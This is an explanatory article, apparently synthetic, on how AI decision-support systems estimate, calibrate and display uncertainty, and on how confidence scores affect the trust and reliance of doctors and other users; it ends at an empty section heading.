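# Communicating Uncertainty in AI Decision Support, and the Place of Uncertainty and Robustness in Trustworthiness

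## Uncertainty, robustness and trust in AI decision support

An AI decision-support system gives advice or a prediction to a person, who then makes the final decision. Such systems advise doctors on diagnoses, loan officers on credit risk and universities on which students may drop out. Some of the advice is wrong, and the person often cannot tell which. Researchers therefore study uncertainty (how likely a particular answer is to be wrong) and robustness (how well performance holds up when conditions change) as well as average accuracy. Both affect trust, because a warning about a doubtful answer helps only if the person acts on it.

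In skin cancer diagnosis, researchers have measured how AI advice affects clinicians' accuracy. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of ten studies published up to 2022, compared clinicians working with and without AI help. With AI, average sensitivity, the share of cancers that clinicians caught, rose from 74.8% to 81.1%. Specificity, the share of harmless lesions they correctly cleared, rose from 81.5% to 86.1%. Clinicians who were not dermatologists gained most. The margins of error are wide, though, and such comparisons are scarce in primary care. Of the 15 studies in the review *The Use of Artificial Intelligence for Skin Disease Diagnosis in Primary Care*, only four compared clinicians' diagnoses with and without the tool.

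### An invented example

Suppose a family doctor photographs a mole on a patient's arm. An image model trained on photographs from dermatology clinics computes a probability that the mole is malignant. A screen displays the result to the doctor, for example as "malignant, 80%". The doctor then refers the patient to a specialist or sends her home. This system and all the figures given for it below are invented.

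Things can go wrong at each step. The model's estimate may be inaccurate. The screen may leave out important information, such as that the training photographs contained almost nothing like this mole. Or the estimate and the screen may both be sound, but the doctor may ignore them because last week's advice was bad.

High average accuracy does not answer three separate questions: how likely the system is to be right about this lesion, how well it performs when the camera, clinic or patients change, and how much the doctor should depend on it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that a patient wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case, which she cannot learn from an average over other people. They also reproduce two test photographs that an image network misclassified while giving its answers probabilities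 of 83% and 88%, so the probabilities a system reports need checking too.

### Two lesions that both come out at 50%

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the outcome itself, and more training data of the same kind would not remove it. For example, half of all moles that would look like lesion A in a photograph are malignant, so a model that had learned this proportion perfectly would still predict a 50% chance of malignancy.

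Lesion B sits on a skin tone that hardly appears in the training photographs. A dermatologist who has treated many such patients might recognise it, but the model's estimate is unreliable because it had so little relevant data to learn from. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned and which more or better data could reduce. (Skin tone is a current concern in the field, and the subject of *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (2024), by Groh, Badri and colleagues.) Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the distinction with a Swahili word and a coin toss. Someone may be exactly as unsure whether *kichwa* means head or tail as how a coin will land, but only the first uncertainty can be resolved, by checking a dictionary.

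However, the doctor can see the same number for both lesions. Suppose many versions of the model fit the training data about equally well. For lesion A, every version gives 50%, while for lesion B, half give 95% and half give 5%. The doctor sees only the average, which is 50% for both.

Information theory offers a way to pull the two apart. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ it is

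$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which comes to 1 bit at 50% and about 0.29 bits at either 95% or 5%. The standard decomposition takes the entropy of the averaged prediction as the total, counts the average entropy within each version as aleatoric, and counts the remainder, which comes from the versions disagreeing, as epistemic. Lesion A has 1 bit of total uncertainty, all of it aleatoric. Lesion B also has 1 bit, of which 0.29 is aleatoric and 0.71 epistemic.

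It helps a doctor to know where the uncertainty comes from, because a doctor can usually wait, order a test or ask a colleague. For lesion A, the sensible step is a biopsy, since a better reading of the same photograph won't help. For lesion B, it may be enough to show the mole to someone with the right experience. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that someone who must decide on the spot may not care about the source of the uncertainty.

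The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. If the doctor adds a magnified image of lesion A, and that image separates moles from melanomas, uncertainty that looked irreducible disappears. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on adjusting uncertainty estimates, also notes that measuring something extra can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that a model with more inputs needs more data to fit, so epistemic uncertainty tends to rise. They conclude that the labels only make sense relative to a fixed set of inputs, outcomes and candidate models. Researchers also disagree about how to classify errors that come from choosing too simple a type of model. According to *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025), some count as aleatoric any uncertainty that the best model of the chosen type cannot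 resolve, while others count only what no possible model could resolve.

Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that shrinks with more data, without saying which data, and this omission matters for lesion B. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, builds a small counterexample in which all the training data comes from one region, and a hidden fact determines the answers in a second region but doesn't affect the data from the first. The uncertainty about the second region stays at one full bit however many examples are collected from the first, but a single example from the second removes it. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere would reduce.

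If the clinics that supplied the photographs see almost no dark-skinned patients, ten times as many photographs from those clinics may help little with lesion B, while a modest batch from a different clinic may help a lot. Young's proof concerns a deliberately simple problem. Real lesions on light and dark skin share some features, so some of what a model learns from one group should carry over to the other. Developers have to measure how much carries over.

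### When the clinic changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build and test a system and the data it receives in use. Family doctors take photographs with phones, whereas the dermatology clinics used good cameras. Family doctors also see different patients, and this alone can change how reliable the system's advice is, even if every photograph is perfect.

Suppose the system catches 80% of malignant lesions and correctly clears 90% of benign ones. In the dermatology clinic, 300 of every 1,000 photographed lesions are malignant. The system flags 240 of those, along with 70 of the 700 benign ones, so 240 of its 310 warnings are right, or 77%. In the family practice, only 20 of every 1,000 lesions are malignant. The system flags 16 of those and 98 benign ones, so 16 of its 114 warnings are right, or 14%. A display that still attaches the clinic's 77% to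 each warning misleads the doctor, even though the model has not changed and catches the same share of cancers.

Whether this system is robust depends on which property is meant. Its sensitivity held up when it moved to the family practice, but the meaning of its warnings changed. Robustness is best understood as how far a stated property, usually accuracy, holds under specified changes, and a claim that names neither the property nor the changes is of very little use.

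Distribution shift also threatens the uncertainty estimate itself. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's coin example, one can estimate the coin's bias from a run of tosses and put an interval around the estimate. If somebody may swap the coin between tosses, the interval loses its meaning, and they think assessing uncertainty becomes difficult, if not impossible. Lesion B is a mild version of this problem in the dermatology clinic, where such patients are rare, but in a practice where they make up half the list, the gap in the training data comes up every day.

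### How much should the doctor depend on it?

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work on AI advice still uses, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, such as a doctor following a system's advice. Trust makes her more likely to follow it, but time pressure, workload and confidence in her own judgement also affect what she does. She may skip software she trusts on a busy afternoon, or follow advice she distrusts because she has no better idea.

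Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the system. Researchers commonly break it into properties such as reliability, robustness and transparency, according to *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023). In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg argue that we need to specify what a person trusts the system to do. They call this the contract, and a system is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. The contract includes the context, so the invented mole-reading system might keep the contract "reads moles correctly on skin like that in its training photographs" but break the broader contract "reads moles correctly".

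People may trust a system that isn't trustworthy, or fail to trust one that is. Over-reliance means following wrong advice. After months of good results, the doctor sees "benign" on the screen for lesion B and sends the patient home, but the mole is a melanoma. Under-reliance means rejecting right advice. A colleague who remembers one embarrassing false alarm overrules "malignant" on a type of mole the system classifies well, and misses a cancer. Lee and See report similar failures with older automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them.

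A campaign to raise trust would help the colleague but make the first doctor more dangerous. For this reason, Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". They call the match between trust and capability "calibration", a word machine-learning researchers mostly use for how well confidence scores match the frequency of correct predictions. Matching on average isn't enough for Lee and See, because they also want trust to vary between functions and situations. For the doctor, this means trusting the system a good deal on common skin tones and much less on lesion B. To do that, she needs some indication of which kind of case she is looking at.

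The display strongly affects trust, sometimes for bad reasons. Lee and See cite experiments in which more realistic images made people rely more on automated cues, and others in which cosmetic features of a website changed how credible people found it. They also cite a more useful result, that people gave more weight to reliable sources of information when a display used brightness to show how reliable each one was.

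Jacovi and Miller call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they propose measuring a doctor's trust, secretly making the model worse or better, and then measuring her trust again. If her trust does not change, something else caused it, perhaps the polished interface. By this definition, a doctor can have unwarranted trust in an excellent system. This does no harm until the system deteriorates, for instance after a distribution shift, and nothing prompts her to trust it less.

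### Answer, advice, answer again

To find out whether people depend on advice appropriately, researchers usually run the same kind of experiment. A participant looks at a case and gives an answer. The advice appears. The participant then answers again and may change her mind. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found this two-step design in 20 of them. It has eight possible outcomes:

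| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Usual label | What the doctor did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Switched to good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Held on to her own mistake |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Resisted bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Gave up a correct answer |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Agreed from the start |
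| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Dropped an answer the advice supported |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Ended with the same error as the advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Corrected herself despite the advice |

The first answer matters in the top four rows. Without it, a doctor who agreed with the system from the start looks the same as one who weighed the advice and took it. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures, from Schemmer and colleagues, that use only those four rows. One is how often the person switched when she began wrong and the advice was right. The other is how often she kept her answer when she began right and the advice was wrong.

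Simpler measures, such as how often a doctor agrees with the system, can hide differences in accuracy. Suppose a system classifies 100 lesions as benign or malignant and is right on 80. One doctor accepts all 80 correct answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Another accepts 70 of the correct answers and all 20 wrong ones. Both agree with the system 90% of the time, but the first is right on 90 lesions and the second on 70.

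Trust questionnaires can't replace observing what people do. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked about 300 people to predict which university students would drop out, and gave them advice that was wrong in 4 of 15 cases. The correlation between the trust people reported and how often they agreed with the advice was only 0.25, so reported trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement.

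Their experiment also casts some doubt on the two-step design. Half the participants answered before seeing the advice and half saw it straight away. Buçinca and colleagues had earlier found that answering first reduces over-reliance because it makes people think. But in Spillner and colleagues' experiment, the odds of accepting wrong advice were roughly 1.6 times as high among those who had answered first. Together, the two results suggest that asking for a first answer can change the behaviour researchers want to measure, though one task with imagined consequences does not overturn the earlier finding. A reliance figure from a two-step study may therefore not carry over to a clinic where the advice is on the screen from the beginning.

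In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers rather than doctors, and they often did tasks outside their expertise. Jacovi and Miller would say that an experiment does not measure trust at all if its participants have nothing to lose. Spillner and colleagues, for example, paid their participants £3 each, whatever the participants decided about the students.

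## How a confidence score is made and checked

The "80%" on the family doctor's screen starts as a set of raw scores. For each possible diagnosis, the last layer of the neural network produces one number, called a logit, which may be positive or negative and has no fixed scale. The softmax function turns the logits into shares that add up to 1. With $K$ possible answers and logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, answer $k$ gets the share

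$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose the logits for one photograph are 3 for melanoma, 1 for an ordinary mole and 0 for a harmless wart. Softmax turns them into about 84%, 11% and 4%, and the system displays the largest as "melanoma, 84%".

The 84% is calculated without checking how often such answers are right. Doubling all the network's logits would raise the score for the same answer to 98%. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls softmax values "pseudoprobabilities" for this reason.

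Any link between the scores and real frequencies has to come from training. Networks usually learn by minimising the negative log-likelihood, a penalty of $-\ln p$ on each training case, where $p$ is the share the network gave to the true answer. With unlimited data, the true probabilities would give the lowest average penalty. But a large network can classify nearly all of its finite training set correctly and then reduce the penalty further by inflating its logits. Raising the share for a correct answer from 90% to 99% cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010. The inflated scores are too high on new cases, where some of the network's answers are wrong.

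In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that a network's probabilities got worse late in training even as its answers improved. The network was classifying images from CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 categories. Its error on test images fell from 29% to 27%, while its negative log-likelihood on those images got worse.

### Calibration, bin by bin

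A system is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is correct. Writing $\hat{Y}$ for the system's answer, $Y$ for the truth and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence score,

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Nobody can check this exactly, because hardly any two cases share precisely the same score. Researchers instead sort the test cases into bins by confidence, for example everything from 80% to 90%, and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

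$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $n$ is the number of cases, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. An ECE of 0.05 means confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points on average.

### Two models with no calibration error

ECE can be zero for a score that is no help with any particular case. Take two invented models that each answer the same 100 cases and get 75 right. (There are more than two possible answers, or a model with 45% confidence in one answer would switch to the other.)

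| Model | Cases | Confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 75% | 75 |
| B | 60 | 95% | 57 |
| B | 40 | 45% | 18 |

Model A is calibrated because it is right on 75 of the 100 cases it scores at 75%. Model B is also calibrated because it is right on 57 of the 60 cases it scores at 95% and 18 of the 40 it scores at 45%. Both have an ECE of zero. But a doctor who has time to double-check 40 cases can use Model B's scores to choose the 40 that contain 22 of the 25 errors. Model A gives every case the same score, so she has to choose at random and can expect to find about 10 errors.

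Unlike Model A, Model B shows discrimination, which is the degree to which confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. Model A gets 0.5, the same as guessing, and Model B gets 0.82.

The Brier score is sensitive to both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared distance between the confidence score $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

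$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{p}_i - o_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. For Model A,

$$\frac{75 \times 0.25^2 + 25 \times 0.75^2}{100} = 0.1875,$$

and for Model B,

$$\frac{57 \times 0.05^2 + 3 \times 0.95^2 + 18 \times 0.55^2 + 22 \times 0.45^2}{100} = 0.1275.$$

A decomposition that Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, set out for a whole family of such scores shows where the difference comes from. If $C$ is the true share of right answers at a given confidence, the expected Brier score is

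$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat{P}-C)^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[C(1-C)\bigr].$$

The first term is the squared calibration error, which is zero for both models. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the user knows the score. For Model A, the second term is $0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.1875$, which is the entire total. Model B's second term is smaller because its scores separate the easy cases from the hard ones.

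Because the Brier score adds the two terms together, it can also hide poor calibration. Suppose Model B gave 99% and 55% in place of 95% and 45%. Its ECE would rise to 0.064, but its Brier score would only rise to 0.132, still far better than Model A's. It makes sense to report both measures. (Published Brier scores are not always comparable, since many researchers sum the squared distances over all possible answers and some take the square root.)

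### How bins and small samples distort ECE

Wide bins can hide errors in confidence scores. If a model gives 82% confidence to answers that are right 88% of the time, and 88% confidence to equally many answers that are right 82% of the time, every score is off by six points. But a bin from 80% to 90% shows no gap, because average confidence and accuracy are both 85%. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports that calibration error is underestimated in this way with 15 bins, the usual number.

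Small samples, by contrast, mostly raise the measured ECE. If a bin holds ten answers, each with a perfectly calibrated confidence of 80%, the share that turns out right will differ from 80% by nearly ten points on average, through chance alone. With 1,000 answers, the average gap is about one point. ECE uses absolute gaps, so a chance excess of right answers in one bin does not cancel a shortfall in another. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 cases and 15 equally wide bins, and the measured ECE was consistently large.

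The distortion can lead developers to choose the wrong correction. Roelofs and colleagues compared three ways of correcting the scores of ten image networks. Choosing by standard ECE gave the same correction as choosing by their best estimate of the true error for only three of the ten networks. Choosing by a version of ECE that puts equally many cases in each bin, and adds bins only as long as accuracy keeps rising with confidence, gave the same correction for seven. The best estimate came from curves fitted to the data, so both counts are approximate.

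Estimates of ECE improve slowly with more data. According to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the sample size, and the error bound shrinks at the same rate, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many cases. Berta and colleagues estimate calibration error without bins. They fit a correction to the model's scores on some of the cases, apply it to the rest, and measure how much the scores improve. No correction can improve the scores by more than the true calibration error, so this method underestimates that error on average. They also prove that an unbiased estimate is impossible even in the simplest setting. With only a few hundred patients, an ECE of 2% is therefore weak evidence that a system is better calibrated than one with an ECE of 4%.

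### Correcting the scores

Temperature scaling is the simplest common correction. Developers divide every logit by one number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}.$$

They choose the $T$ that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out cases, which were not used in training. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it. In the melanoma example, $T = 2$ lowers the confidence from 84% to 63%. The largest logit stays the largest, so the system's answers and accuracy do not change.

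Researchers in 2005 found that neural networks were well calibrated on two-way choices. Guo and colleagues presented evidence that the networks of 2017 were badly overconfident, and introduced temperature scaling to correct them. On CIFAR-100, they measured an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer network and 4.9% for a small network of an older design. Temperature scaling reduced the large network's ECE to 1.3%. A correction with about 10,000 adjustable numbers, compared with one for temperature scaling, overfitted the held-out cases and raised the ECE to 25.5%.

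Newer image classifiers are often underconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found most models only slightly overconfident on familiar data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested three designs from 2021 to 2023 on ImageNet, a standard set of web photographs in 1,000 categories, and found that their confidence was too low. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2% of images but had an ECE of 9.4%. An earlier design, the Vision Transformer, was right on 81.8% with an ECE of 3.8%. After temperature scaling, ConvNeXt had the lower ECE, at 1.6% compared with 2.1% for the Vision Transformer. Hekler and colleagues could not say which change in design or training caused the underconfidence, and a developer cannot assume that a model is overconfident or underconfident without measuring it.

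Results on web photographs also carried over poorly to medicine. Hekler and colleagues retrained four designs on skin lesions, breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and retinal scans. The more elaborate corrections had worked best on the web photographs in ImageNet, but temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable on the medical images. Correction helped about as much on skin lesions as on web photographs, and less on the other three. The breast ultrasound figures deserve some caution because that dataset has only 780 images. Even if all of them were used for testing, 15 bins would hold an average of 52 images each.

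All such corrections need held-out cases that resemble the ones the system will meet. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) warns that if the held-out set is too small, the guarantee can be too weak to be useful in practice. If the patients or cameras change later, the fitted temperature may no longer suit them.

### Asking several networks

Temperature scaling doesn't help with lesion B, the mole on a skin tone that rarely appears in the training photographs. It applies the same rule to every set of logits, so two photographs with the same logits get the same score, whatever the source of the uncertainty. To detect epistemic uncertainty, developers need to compare several plausible models.

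To build an ensemble, developers train, say, five networks from different random starting points. They average the networks' softmax outputs to get the displayed score, and estimate epistemic uncertainty from the networks' disagreement, using the same entropy calculation as for lesions A and B. This takes roughly five times the computing of a single network, both for training and for each prediction.

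Bayesian neural networks replace the single value of each weight with a probability distribution, which in principle covers every version of the model consistent with the data. Exact calculation is infeasible for large networks, so developers approximate. One popular approximation, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off a random selection of the network's units, runs the photograph through, and repeats this perhaps 30 times with different selections. This requires training only one network but making 30 predictions per patient. Hullman and colleagues write that computing demands limit the use of Bayesian methods on images and text.

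Disagreement among the networks is better evidence of uncertainty than agreement is of correctness, because five networks trained on the same clinics' photographs share the same gaps and may all misread lesion B in the same way. Developers also have to check the calibration of the averaged score, as they would for any other confidence score.

### Calibrated on average, wrong for a subgroup

Suppose the mole-reading system gives 1,000 answers at 80% confidence, and 800 are right. Of those answers, 900 are for light-skinned patients, and 747 of them (83%) are right. The other 100 are for dark-skinned patients, and 53 are right. The system is perfectly calibrated at 80% overall, but its 80% answers are right only 53% of the time for dark-skinned patients. Neither ECE nor temperature scaling will reveal this, because both pool all patients.

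Checking calibration within each group is an obvious remedy, but it can fail in the same way one level down. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, give the example of a lender that assigns every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repaying. The prediction is calibrated for the community, and it still shuts out the members who would have repaid. (This is Model A again, with people in place of cases.)

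They proposed multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group in a large, overlapping collection. For each group $S$ in the collection and each predicted probability $v$, the people in $S$ who receive the prediction $v$ must have an average true probability within a small margin $\alpha$ of $v$:

$$\bigl|\,v - \mathbb{E}[\,p^*_i \mid i \in S,\ x_i = v\,]\,\bigr| \le \alpha,$$

where $x_i$ is the prediction for person $i$ and $p^*_i$ the true probability. The collection might contain every group that four recorded attributes can define. It cannot contain every conceivable group, because that would demand perfect predictions. The basic algorithm searches for a group and a score level where the predictions are off, shifts those predictions, and repeats until it finds no more violations. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the corrected predictions are at least as accurate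 as the originals, measured by squared distance from the true probabilities.

Multicalibration doesn't equalise every kind of error between groups. In another of their examples, nobody can tell in advance which of ten days will be rainy in either of two cities. A forecaster gives each day an 80% chance of rain in the first city and 20% in the second, and it rains on eight days in the first and two in the second. The forecasts are calibrated, yet the days that turned out sunny had been given an 80% chance of rain in the first city and only 20% in the second.

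The main drawback of multicalibration is the amount of data it needs. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ cases, against $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for ordinary calibration. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an error of 0.05 corresponds to 8,000 cases rather than 400. Ordinary calibration needs fewer cases because a model can satisfy it by giving everyone the average, which is easy to estimate. The proof's error measure also weights each group by its size, so a target of 0.05 places no constraint on a group that makes up 4% of patients. Anyone worried about a small group has to set a much stricter target or test that group separately.

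If the list of groups is short and fixed, the amount of data required stays on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$, though ten overlapping groups can already divide patients into 1,024 combinations. Predicting many possible diagnoses at once requires far more data. According to *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026), the exponent of $1/\varepsilon$ is $d+2$ when the prediction consists of $d$ numbers, so at an error of 0.05 each additional number multiplies the requirement by about 20. Hullman and colleagues consider multicalibration impractical for tasks with even a moderately large number of possible answers. Weaker versions need less data. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) calculates a more than 200-fold reduction at a loose tolerance of 0.25.

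With enough data, multicalibration works in practice. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Meta runs on hundreds of its models. Engineers list features such as age and country, and the algorithm finds the miscalibrated groups itself. In live tests, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a close relative of temperature scaling, on 24 of 27 models. Across more than 120 models, it reduced ECE in 86% of cases. These are Meta's own figures, from web services with far more data than a clinic has.

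Where data is scarcer, setting some of it aside for a separate multicalibration step may not be worthwhile. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which, on some benchmarks, ordinary calibration methods gave better results within groups than multicalibration with held-out data.

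## How people use a displayed confidence score

Designers display a confidence score so that a doctor will follow the system when it is probably right and think harder when it may be wrong. In most experiments, people follow the advice more often when the score is high, but their decisions improve much less reliably.

### More trust in confident answers, but no better decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in the 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and how often people with each attribute earned that much. After 20 practice cases, they did 40 more. For each, they made their own prediction, saw some information from a model, and chose between the model's prediction and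 their own. Half of the participants saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of 10 it is correct on similar people. A correct final answer earned 5 cents and a wrong one cost 2 cents.

Without confidence scores, participants chose the model's prediction about equally often whatever its confidence. With scores, they chose it much more often when its confidence was above 80%, and apparently somewhat less often when it was below 60%. The pattern held even when the researchers hid the prediction itself, so that participants had to hand over the case blind. The scores therefore moved trust towards the cases where the model deserved it, but final accuracy did not improve significantly. (With 36 people on each side, the experiment could have missed a small gain.)

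Participants working alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every confidence level. People already mostly agreed with its high-confidence predictions, so there was little to gain there. The cases where its confidence was low were hard for people too.

Doubting the system when its confidence is low may not help the doctor. Suppose, for illustration, that the mole-reading system is right on 55 of 100 low-confidence lesions, the doctor is right on 51, and the two agree on 70. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so the system is right on 17 of the other 30 lesions and the doctor on 13. If she always keeps her own answer, she gets 51 right. If she ignores the warning and follows the system, she gets 55. The warning helps only if she can identify some of the 13 cases where she is right and the system is wrong.

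Zhang and colleagues tried to give half their participants that kind of advantage by withholding marital status, the most informative attribute, from the model. But the model's accuracy dropped only from 84% to 83%, so the extra knowledge helped little. They also tried replacing the score with a chart showing how much each attribute contributed to the prediction. The nine people who saw the chart trusted the model about equally whatever its confidence, like those who saw no score.

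### Users rarely notice a miscalibrated score

The scores in that experiment were well calibrated. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of miscalibrated scores in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, a task on which people alone are right about 65% of the time. A simulated AI was right on 70% of the photographs and displayed its confidence as a percentage with a pointer on a coloured bar. Its confidence averaged 60% for a third of the participants, 70% for another third and 80% for the rest. All participants classified ten practice photographs, filled in a survey and then classified 30 more.

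A second experiment, with another 126 people, added help during practice. Participants read a statement that the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and found out whether each of their answers was correct. In the table, the gain is the percentage-point rise in accuracy from the first answer to the final one.

| AI's average confidence | Noticed the error, no help | Gain, no help | Noticed the error, with help | Gain, with help |
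|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 6.5 | 76% | 7.0 |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | – | 11.9 | – | 12.5 |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 7.2 | 74% | 8.0 |

Without help, most people who worked with a miscalibrated AI thought its confidence was about right. Their assessments were slightly less accurate than random choices among the survey's three options. These errors also affected their decisions. They accepted wrong advice from the overconfident AI 41% of the time, up from 28%, and they rejected correct advice from the underconfident AI more often. In both cases, they lost roughly 40% of the benefit of a calibrated score.

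Participants had little chance of noticing, because without feedback they could only compare the AI's answers with their own guesses. Feedback on ten cases would not have been enough either, since chance alone often produces a ten-point gap in so small a sample. It takes about 64 cases with known outcomes before a ten-point gap is twice the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation. A family doctor may be slow to collect that many outcomes, because she has to wait for biopsy results and may never learn what happened to the patients she sent home.

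With help, about three-quarters of the participants recognised the problem, but their accuracy barely changed. Those using the overconfident AI accepted wrong advice less often but rejected correct advice more often. They also lost trust in the AI's predictions, although these were as accurate as before. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an overconfident AI as they would an arrogant coworker.

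The wording of the warning may also have played a part. Its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, but the actual gap was 10. Anyone who relied on this example would have overcorrected. Because the warning and the feedback were given together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Li and colleagues conclude that developers should fix the scores themselves, which fits their results, because a warning that a score is too high doesn't help doctors much if they still have to guess by how much.

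### Confident when right, hesitant when wrong

Li and colleagues called their AI calibrated if its average confidence equalled its average accuracy, which doesn't require the scores to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses "calibrated" in yet another sense. The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle, saw advice from a simulated AI labelled high, medium or low confidence, and answered again. The AI was right on ten of the 20 puzzles, whereas people in a pilot study had solved only about 26% on their own.

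On eight puzzles, the AI was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, which the researchers called calibrated. Participants' accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 percentage points after they received the AI's advice. Accuracy rose by only 2 points on the seven puzzles where the AI was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. On the other five, the AI's confidence was labeled medium.

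A single answer can't be calibrated or miscalibrated in the usual sense, and even a perfectly calibrated system gives some wrong answers with high confidence. Fregosi and colleagues, however, define a wrong answer with a high confidence label as miscalibrated. Their eight good puzzles were distinguished by perfect discrimination, so the experiment mainly shows how much people gain when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

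Every participant saw both kinds of puzzle, mixed together, without knowing which was which. Of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label was accurate on eight and misleading on seven, so overall it was nearly worthless. Participants' behaviour is consistent with trusting high confidence and doubting low confidence. The gap between 20 points and 2 is therefore between puzzles where that rule worked and puzzles where it failed, not between two systems a hospital could buy. The two sets also contained different puzzles, so part of the gap may come from their difficulty, as Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge.

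People rated the advice more by its confidence than by its quality. On a four-point scale, they rated high-confidence advice 2.48 for usefulness and low-confidence advice 1.87. Advice with a fitting label scored 2.21 and advice with a misleading one scored 2.09, a much smaller difference. A developer who chose the display that users called most helpful could easily end up with the most overconfident one.

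Good discrimination also helps in theory. *AI-supported clinical decision-making* simulated doctors working with an AI whose confidence was high when it was right and low when it was wrong. The simulated doctors generally made better decisions with the AI, even when it was not very competent. But this is close to a best case, because the simulation assumed the AI's excellent discrimination and had the doctors adjust their trust by formula.

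### Percentages, labels, frequencies and ranges

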